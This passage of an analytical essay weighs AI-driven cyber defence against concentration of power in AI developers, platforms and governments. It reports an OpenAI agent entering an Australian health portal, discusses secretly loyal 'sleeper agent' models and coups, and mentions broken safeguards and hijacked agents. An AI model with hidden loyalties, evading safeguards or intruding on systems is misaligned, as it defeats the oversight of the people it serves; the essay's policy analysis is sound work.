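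If that is right, AI that erodes a strong defensive advantage could harm states more than AI that makes an already bad position slightly worse. The model fits criminals poorly. A ransomware gang has no territory to lose, and a bank can't deter it by building attack agents because the law forbids the bank to use them. Banks and households benefit from cheaper defence whether attackers or defenders start with the advantage.

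### Nobody can patch a person

Unlike a computer break-in, fraud depends on misleading a person. A patch protects every computer that installs it, however many times attackers retry the repaired flaw, but a warning works only on some people, some of the time. If a trained employee falls for one convincing message in 100, a fraudster who sends her 100 different ones has a 63% chance of deceiving her at least once. Better training might halve her error rate, but an AI agent can offset that by doubling the number of messages at almost no cost.

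Persuasion therefore seems to fail the first two of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. Full protection doesn't reliably stop an attack on a person, because even a well-informed customer can be deceived when tired or frightened. There is also no finite list of lies for a bank to work through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future research, and their argument is no reason to expect defenders to eventually win if both sides simply produce more messages and more warnings.

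Early access to new models also helps defenders less against fraud. A fraudster doesn't need the newest model to write a plausible fake message from a bank, and the bank has no list of known flaws to fix before he gets a better model.

The two problems overlap because many break-ins start with a deceived employee. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A firm can make an employee's mistake less harmful by, for example, using passkeys. These login credentials stay on her device and work only with the genuine site, so she can't type them into a fake one. Passkeys don't help if a caller persuades her to approve a real payment to a criminal.

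Banks have a better chance of stopping fraud at a later stage, because the fraudster needs an account to receive the money. Suppose a bank account under a false name costs him $200 and each theft brings in $150. If the bank closes the account after five thefts, the account has cost him $40 per theft, and he keeps $110 of each $150. If a defensive agent connects the victims' reports and the bank closes the account after the first theft, he loses $50 on each account. These figures are invented, and he can look for richer victims or cheaper accounts. But he can't prevent the closure by writing a more convincing message, and the bank doesn't have to make its customers harder to fool.

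## Does automated defence give too much power to the companies that run it?

A bank that can close a fraudster's account can close anyone else's too. Automated defence could put that kind of power over everyone's AI agents into the hands of a few companies. The argument runs as follows:

1. Good defence needs the most capable AI models, data from many customers and the right to block.
2. Few companies have all three.
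3. Everyone else comes to depend on those companies.
4. A company that can block harmful agents can also block its rivals and critics.

### How much does the best model matter?

Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work. In a company test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, a model anyone can buy, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Both models' training data may have included information about some of these flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which works with Anthropic to secure the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of the previous version.

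The extra flaws matter a great deal to Mozilla, because each one it fixes protects everyone who uses Firefox, but much less to a dentist's practice that hasn't installed last year's updates. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the bottleneck as checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

Broad data also helps, though perhaps less than the argument implies. In the central banks' simulation of money laundering, the payment system's scores improved the banks' results only modestly. Every firm has the right to block agents on its own network, but only a large platform can block an agent from millions of people's accounts at once.

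Google and Microsoft come closest to having the models, the data and the platforms. Most security companies have data from their customers' machines but rent the model. Simons, Saeri and colleagues point out in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) that training a leading model takes scarce computing power but turning one into a working agent doesn't, so many companies can build agents. Which companies can build strong defensive agents therefore depends largely on whom the developers allow to use their strongest models.

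### Who gets the strongest cyber models?

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, from over 15 countries. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access as well, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

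OpenAI relied more on checking applicants' identities. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reports that by April the company's Trusted Access programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still found that leading models often refused their requests. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider security programme, into two tiers. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers.

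| Tier, late 2026 | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised practice attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
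| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals, mostly on older models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing, with fewer refusals on the newest models |

The access tier greatly affects how often safeguards block the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on simulated multi-stage attacks, running it 50 times. Without special access, safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. Because the test used attacks, it doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks ordinary defensive work.

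Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to prove their identity and describe their security work. Most must also let Anthropic keep data on their use so that it can look for misuse. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Although that is quick for a firm that plans ahead, it is slow for one with an intruder in its network.

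More people can apply than in April, but independent researchers still can't apply for the tiers that allow practice attacks. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for members of Daybreak Red. Members need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model.

### The case for restriction

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) argues that the limits are justified because the same skills serve attack and defence. The test with 50 attempts supports this. If Anthropic offered everyone the Red Team settings, any paying customer could use a model that completed two-thirds of the simulated attacks. Checking identities lets the company help defenders without offering criminals the same settings.

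Restriction also gives defenders time. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, so the true number may be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Starting with large software makers is sensible because one repair by Apple protects millions of people outside Glasswing.

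It does less for organisations with software of their own. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most about 0.1% of that number. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, describes small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects as particularly vulnerable and recommends that Congress fund their defences. OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* doesn't promise them funding or access to a model.

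There is a strong case for checking applicants, but that doesn't mean the developer alone should judge them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Refused applicants can try again after a week, but Anthropic makes that decision too. A security researcher complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI had rejected an application even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff replied that they couldn't give a reason or overrule the result, and that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a software fault, but applicants who get no reason can't tell whether they were rejected by mistake or on purpose. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

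Developers also compete with some of the companies they admit. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and lets large business customers use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. A security firm that wants to build a service for its own customers under the programme needs Anthropic's approval for each one, and can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic has a safety reason for this rule, since it can't easily supervise what another firm's customers ask, but the rule also favours Claude Security.

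Customers become more dependent on a supplier as they build their work around it. A hospital that has trained its staff on one defensive agent and connected it to every system may need months to replace it. Under OpenAI's terms, even a signed contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. If the hospital's security firm loses access, the hospital loses part of its protection because of a decision it had no say in. When many customers depend on one model, they are also exposed to the same mistakes.

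### Amazon against Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, shows how hard it can be to separate security from competition. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents couldn't use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity then declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant's requests resembled those of an ordinary browser, and that Perplexity ignored repeated demands to stop and sent private account information to its own servers.

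Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet away from Amazon's customers, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has a second commercial interest because it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily banned Perplexity's assistant from Amazon, but higher-court orders kept the ban from taking effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the same American law that restricts counter-attacks. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without permission. He considered the assistant a tool, not a person,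 and noted that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. He concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, claiming that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the appeal judges. It also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 1 December the California court dismissed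 parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

The August ruling gives users' agents only limited protection. It restricts when a platform can treat an unwelcome agent as a hacker, but it doesn't require any shop to serve agents. Amazon didn't need a court order to block Muse. The reasoning also depends on Comet running on the user's own computer, so an assistant that runs in its maker's data centre and contacts the shop from there might not get the same protection.

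Amazon's security concern is reasonable. A hijacked assistant with access to a customer's account could order goods and read her address, and Amazon can't inspect Perplexity's servers. But if Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers of honest agents have a reason to disguise them, and then Amazon can't tell those agents from a thief's. A platform with a real security concern could publish its requirements, apply them to its own agent and admit any other agent that meets them. If no rival could meet the requirements, the platform would probably be protecting its sales.

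### Cloudflare's control over automated visitors

Cloudflare says about a fifth of all websites use its services, so its decisions about which agents to trust affect far more sites than a single shop's decisions do. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of disguising its software to read sites that had forbidden it, and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken an assistant, which fetches a page because a user has just asked about it, for a crawler, which collects pages in bulk. It also said that some of the traffic came from another company's service.

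Cloudflare's defenders point out that website owners choose whom to block, and that a small site can't fend off thousands of crawlers alone. Its critics object that a start-up with a new agent has to satisfy one private company before it can reach much of the web. Both are partly right, because owners can change Cloudflare's settings but many will keep the ones it recommends.

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes for shopping agents build on Cloudflare's method for checking signatures, so Cloudflare's influence could extend to who is allowed to shop. OpenAI has also given Cloudflare and other security companies access to Daybreak, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Cloudflare therefore has wide data, a large role in blocking, and access to restricted models that it doesn't control. This gives outsiders a reason to check how it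 uses its position, but it isn't evidence of abuse.

There is less evidence that companies act against critics than against rivals. Independent researchers need accounts with AI companies to test their models, and a company can close the account of someone whose findings embarrass it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing from account suspensions and lawsuits. The letter shows that fear of retaliation is common, but it is not evidence that companies often punish critics.

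### What could limit this power?

A defender with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't need a developer's permission to use it. Hugging Face analysed its logs this way in July 2026. The risk is that attackers can use the same model with its safeguards removed. That risk arises when a developer releases a more capable model, so a hospital that downloads one that is already public gives attackers nothing new. The hospital needs suitable hardware and staff, and the model will probably be several months behind the best. For most organisations, an open-weight model is more useful as a backup for when a provider refuses a request than as a complete replacement for the provider's model.

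Agents that act for the user can reduce a platform's power. A shopper's agent can compare prices across shops and ignore advertising, which a shop's own agent has little reason to do. However, the shop then has to deal with software that it didn't choose and that someone may have hijacked. The agent's maker also gains some of the platform's power. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser depend less on Amazon's search results, but Perplexity receives pictures of their shopping pages. An agent that runs entirely on the user's computer avoids this, but the user must then keep the agent secure.

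Common standards would let an agent's maker prove the agent's identity once instead of negotiating with every platform. The standards would also have to cover how platforms refuse agents, or they would just make rivals' agents easier to block. For example, a platform might have to state which published requirement an agent had failed. Attackers would read the requirements too and build agents that meet them, so platforms would still have to monitor each agent after admitting it.

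Competition law can force a platform to open up, but security is a recognised defence. When Epic Games challenged Apple's control over iPhone apps, the Ninth Circuit accepted in 2023 that privacy and security were legitimate reasons for Apple's restrictions. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes Apple and Google accept outside app stores, but allows security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A similar rule for agents would require platforms to justify each block. However, a platform that fears a fine might admit an agent it rightly distrusts.

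Such cases usually take years, though authorities can sometimes act sooner. In December 2025, while still investigating Meta, Italy's competition authority ordered the company to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Meta had argued that the chatbots strained its systems.

Outside auditors could examine a random sample of blocked agents and rejected applicants, including those who never complained. They would need to see the evidence behind each decision, which may include private data and the signs the company uses to detect harmful agents. Anyone who stole the auditors' files could learn how to avoid detection. The company could reduce this risk by having auditors work on its premises and take away only their conclusions. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator or a group of customers should choose the auditor.

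### Signs of growing concentration

Market shares can understate concentration when security companies that compete with each other use the same AI model. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, and American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. Ten security companies with 10% of the market each would score only 1,000. But if eight of them run on one developer's model and the other two each use a different model, the same calculation by model gives 6,600 (80² + 10² + 10²). Regulators should therefore ask security companies which model they use.

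Several other figures would also help to show whether a few companies were gaining too much control.

| What to measure | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals without a reason | They become more common, especially for the provider's competitors | More criminals are applying |
| Appeals | Many succeed, which suggests careless first decisions | The company corrects its mistakes more willingly |
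| Access to the newest models | The provider's own products get them much earlier than other firms' products | The provider can supervise its own products more closely |
| Time a customer needs to change supplier | It keeps rising | Each product does more of the customer's work |

A low number of successful appeals isn't reassuring by itself. A company that allows no appeals has none to uphold.

A direct comparison would give stronger evidence that a platform favours its own agent. Suppose an auditor gives the platform's shopping agent and a rival's agent the same 500 purchases, from similar accounts and at the same speed. If the platform blocks five of its own agent's purchases and 60 of the rival's, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The rival's agent might still be less secure, so the auditor would have to test that separately, for example by checking how often each agent obeys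 a prompt injection. If both agents resist prompt injections equally well, the platform should have to explain the 55 extra blocks.

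## Does automated defence give too much power to governments?

Automated defence could let a government see what everyone's agents do, decide which agents may act, and hold systems it could also use for attack or repression. A regulator can make a company explain why it blocked a rival's agent, but when a government controls the defence, only courts, voters and parliaments can demand an explanation, and they may know little about what the government is doing.

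A government can monitor people by joining the records that their AI agents leave. An agent that must show an identifier leaves a record at every service it visits. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of matching these records across organisations, so that investigators can follow a hijacked agent from a hospital to a bank. The same matching would let an official follow a woman whose assistant books a clinic on Monday, pays an immigration lawyer on Tuesday and donates to an opposition party on Wednesday, even though each organisation would know about only one of these errands.

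A government's power to decide who can use defensive AI comes from licences and registries. On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence to supply its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to anyone abroad or to foreigners in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic said it had to cut off all its customers to comply, so American defenders lost the models too.

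An agent can use the same skills to defend computer systems and to attack them. One that finds flaws in a hospital's servers can also find them in a journalist's phone, and a government that learns of a flaw can report it or exploit it. The NSA exploited a flaw in Windows with a tool called EternalBlue. The tool leaked in 2017, and attackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across England.

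### Why the state might need a strong role

Harmful agents can attack many sectors at once. If they hit a bank, a clinic and a water company in the same hour, three regulators may each see one small incident. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that cyber defences organised by sector and country may not cope with such attacks. Governments can also learn of attacks late. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026, but the company didn't tell the authorities until September.

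Private firms also have too little reason to protect other people. Suppose a hosting company could spend $100,000 on security that would save it $40,000 in losses and save everyone else $300,000. Society would be $240,000 better off, but the company would lose $60,000, so it doesn't spend the money. A government can require the protection, subsidise it, or make the company pay for the harm it fails to prevent.

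Only a public authority can lawfully enter a machine without its owner's consent, as the FBI did with court warrants when it deleted the malware PlugX.

These are good reasons for incident reporting, subsidies and warrants. They don't require a government to watch every agent, or even to run a defensive agent outside its own systems.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to go much further. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (somewhat harmful), but the urn may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

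His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- No authority can reliably solve the gravest problems between states.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

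Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Punishment wouldn't deter people who are willing to die, so states would have to catch them before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A freely available AI agent that could guide anyone through mass destruction might be a black ball, and AI also makes it affordable to watch billions of people.

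Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, and each might destroy a city. If the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent people, it would flag 800,000, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might well accept jailing innocent people at that rate after the loss of a few great cities.

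Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball could be fatal, because such a system takes years to build and the warning might come only hours ahead. A state could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on, but replies that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

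Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too much on governance. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule makes some people want to cause destruction. He would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and reduce the number of people who want to use them, though he presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals.

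Suppose Ćirković is right that harsh surveillance creates more would-be destroyers, and that it doubles their number from 8,000 to 16,000. The system would then have to stop more than half of them to make the world safer. A system as effective as Bostrom's would do that easily, but a patchy one might not. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in a novel, so the size of the effect is unknown.

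Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. His argument depends on how likely it is that a black ball exists, which nobody knows. It also supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. It doesn't justify watching every shopping agent to catch fraudsters, because society can survive the frauds that get through.

### Keeping emergency powers temporary

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and when it ended two years later, a new law kept versions of several of the emergency powers. Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, warns that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle even if officials had used it lawfully for years.

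An automated defence could be even harder to remove. Suppose that during a wave of attacks, a government passes a six-month law requiring every agent to register. Banks and hospitals rebuild their systems to check the registry, and by the sixth month switching the registry off would disrupt them. A law with an expiry date should therefore also make the government delete the records it has collected, withdraw the defender's credentials and show that services can work without the defence.

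Better design can limit what a registry reveals. An agent could use a different identifier at each service, and the registry could return only "valid" or "revoked". Investigators could then link the identifiers only with the consent of both a judge and an independent body that holds the key. Bostrom calls this kind of arrangement "structured transparency". It would slow down investigators chasing a hijacked agent, but they could quarantine the agent for a day while they ask for permission. Quarantine orders also need to be open to appeal, because a government could otherwise silence a human-rights group by revoking its agents' identifiers.

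### Defenders loyal to a few officials

Suppose a president wants to cut off the electoral commission's computers on election night. Today, engineers, managers and lawyers would have to help. If the plan needed ten people and each independently had a 70% chance of obeying, all ten would obey only about 3% of the time, though in practice one refusal may encourage others. If a single defensive agent does all ten jobs, the plan depends only on whether that agent obeys.

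Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, but AI systems that obey one leader could remove that dependence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls this risk "singular loyalty" and identifies two others.

One risk is that defensive AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could replace staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build others with the same loyalty, and the armed forces could eventually buy some that had passed every test. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until something triggers it. Hidden loyalty is therefore technically plausible, though this research does not show that anyone has built it into a government's defensive AI.

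The other risk is exclusive access, where a few officials or executives could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or take over the army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Forethought's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. The scenarios involving singular and secret loyalties also assume that AI holds key positions in the government or the armed forces. AI's hacking skill has advanced quickly in AISI's tests, but no army has replaced its soldiers with AI. The danger to elections could come earlier, because an AI would not need robots to cut off a computer network.

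Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups audit them for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to seize power. A national defensive agent could also be required to get approval from two branches of government before cutting off a court, a newspaper or an electoral commission. These safeguards can weaken defence, because an agent that wrongly judges an order illegal may let a real attack continue.

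Forethought would also avoid a single centralised AI project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. Bostrom's argument conflicts with this because it would in theory allow one superpower to impose safety on everyone else. The disagreement depends largely on whether a small group is more likely to destroy civilisation or to seize control of it.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) tries to guard against both rogue AI and excessive government power. He expects regulation to fail somewhere, so he wants a "Plan B" in which a network of laboratories in several democracies would build safe AI to defend against rogue AI.

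He wants several laboratories so that no single failure would be decisive. If one member country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems of about the same strength. Independent groups would also try different approaches and share their results.

A commercial laboratory would have reasons to keep its discoveries from other laboratories and to neglect safe designs that earn little, such as AI that can't act by itself. A government laboratory might use its work against foreign rivals or domestic opponents. Bengio therefore proposes independent nonprofit organisations, funded mostly by governments, whose only mission would be defence against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power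 and some of the money. It would also work with a global body that includes non-democratic countries, and could share some safety methods with those countries.

The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret, because a rogue AI could read anything they published. This secrecy would make the laboratories hard for the public to supervise. More laboratories also give thieves more targets. If each has an independent 2% chance a year of losing its model to a thief, a network of five has a nearly 10% chance a year of at least one theft. A government that funds a laboratory can also threaten to withdraw the money, so the laboratory's independence may be weakest in a crisis.

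Bengio has continued to warn about concentrated power. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), he asks who will control advanced AI and whether that control could threaten democracy. In a 2025 talk, he called for treaties, along with software and hardware to verify that countries keep them. He also described LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop "Scientist AI", which is meant to predict and explain rather than pursue goals, so it could check whether another agent's planned action is dangerous. LawZero has the independence he wanted, but it is a single organisation rather than a network.

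In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three dangers: weak actors could use AI to cause destruction, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and humans could lose control to rogue AI. By July 2026, he was warning that AI was developing faster than the institutions meant to oversee it, according to GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio*.

### Buterin's decentralised defence

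Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to protect people without relying on a central authority. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include software that anyone can prove correct, air filters that slow epidemics, and tools that let users add corrections to misleading posts. He also favours cryptographic proofs that reveal only one fact about a person. An agent could use such a proof to show that it is registered without revealing which agent it is. This would make the agent harder for investigators to trace.

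| | Bengio's network | Buterin's decentralised defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the defences | A few publicly funded laboratories | Anyone |
| Who can inspect them | The laboratories and their overseers | Everyone, including attackers |
| Most useful against | A rogue AI that ordinary defenders can't match | Widespread threats such as software flaws and false information |
| Likely weakness | Someone captures or robs a laboratory | Many people never install the protection |

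A country can pursue both approaches by funding Bengio's laboratories and fixing the software everyone uses. The approaches differ most in how well they might handle a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Bengio's laboratories might have a comparable system ready, while decentralised defences might improve too slowly.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested a last resort that could cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needs weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so the three bodies could stop everyone but couldn't choose whose agents keep running. That power is narrower than control over export licences, which a government can grant to friends and deny to critics. But a shutdown might also stop the agents that defend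 hospitals.

### What governments have done

Britain is building a national programme of defensive agents. In July, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted AI companies to help build a "Cyber Shield" for the country. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". The centre also cautions in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

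On 12 October the British government said that two pilot projects had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in its own systems, and that it would extend the work (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Repairing its own systems gives a government little power over anyone else. Ministers also want ways to contain incidents involving AI agents and to support those affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026). These emergency plans are more sensitive, because containment could mean cutting off other people's agents.

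The government is also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the announcement creates no new regulatory power and no duty for AI developers. She adds that the reporting rules might apply only to victims. Victims often can't tell which company's agent attacked them, as Hugging Face found, so rules that didn't cover developers would miss some of the best evidence.

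Australia's investigation of the health portal break-in produced 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to UA.News, they include mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to criminal law. With mandatory reporting, a government can learn about serious incidents without seeing what everyone's agents do.

Japan passed a law on active cyber defence in May 2025. It lets the government analyse technical data, such as internet addresses, from communications that cross the country's borders. It also lets the police and armed forces enter and disable servers used in attacks, normally with advance approval from an independent commission. A national defender might need both powers, and the law puts them under outside review, though it isn't specifically about AI. The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, supports national and cross-border centres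 that use AI to detect threats.

Besides planning to let vetted companies hack foreign criminals, the Trump administration issued an executive order in June 2026 on testing advanced models before release. Axios notes that the order made testing voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system. But that same month the administration used export controls to require licences for Anthropic's two models, after failing to persuade the company to pause their release.

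### States that rent their defenders

A country that rents its defensive agents from abroad can lose access to them through a decision it had no say in. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". If computing power did run short, a government would probably want its own agencies served first.

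An official told Axios that the June export controls followed another company's claim to have broken Mythos's safeguards. The models had to stay locked down until the American government had strengthened its own security, which the official said could happen within weeks. This protected American interests, but a foreign bank that used Mythos to look for flaws had to stop.

In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested the models. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Britain has since worked with the White House to keep its access. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called dependence on foreign technology a question of "democratic power", because voters can't use their government to control technology that is outside the government's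 control.

Hiring a second supplier helps only if a different government controls it, because one order from the American government could stop both OpenAI and Anthropic. The supplier's government may also learn what the defender sees, since American law can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad.

An open-weight model avoids much of this, because nobody can recall a copy that a country already runs on its own machines. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap roughly indicates how much ability the country would lose by switching to one. But the model might contain a hidden loyalty to the country that built it. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might insert one, and nobody can reliably rule one out. The country could limit the damage by letting the model analyse logs but not control equipment.

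Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone. Several could share the cost, and a network like Bengio's would let them do this without depending on one member. They could also negotiate a notice period with the United States, so that a hospital had, for example, 90 days to replace its defender. But the United States might ignore that promise in an emergency, when the hospital would most need its defender.
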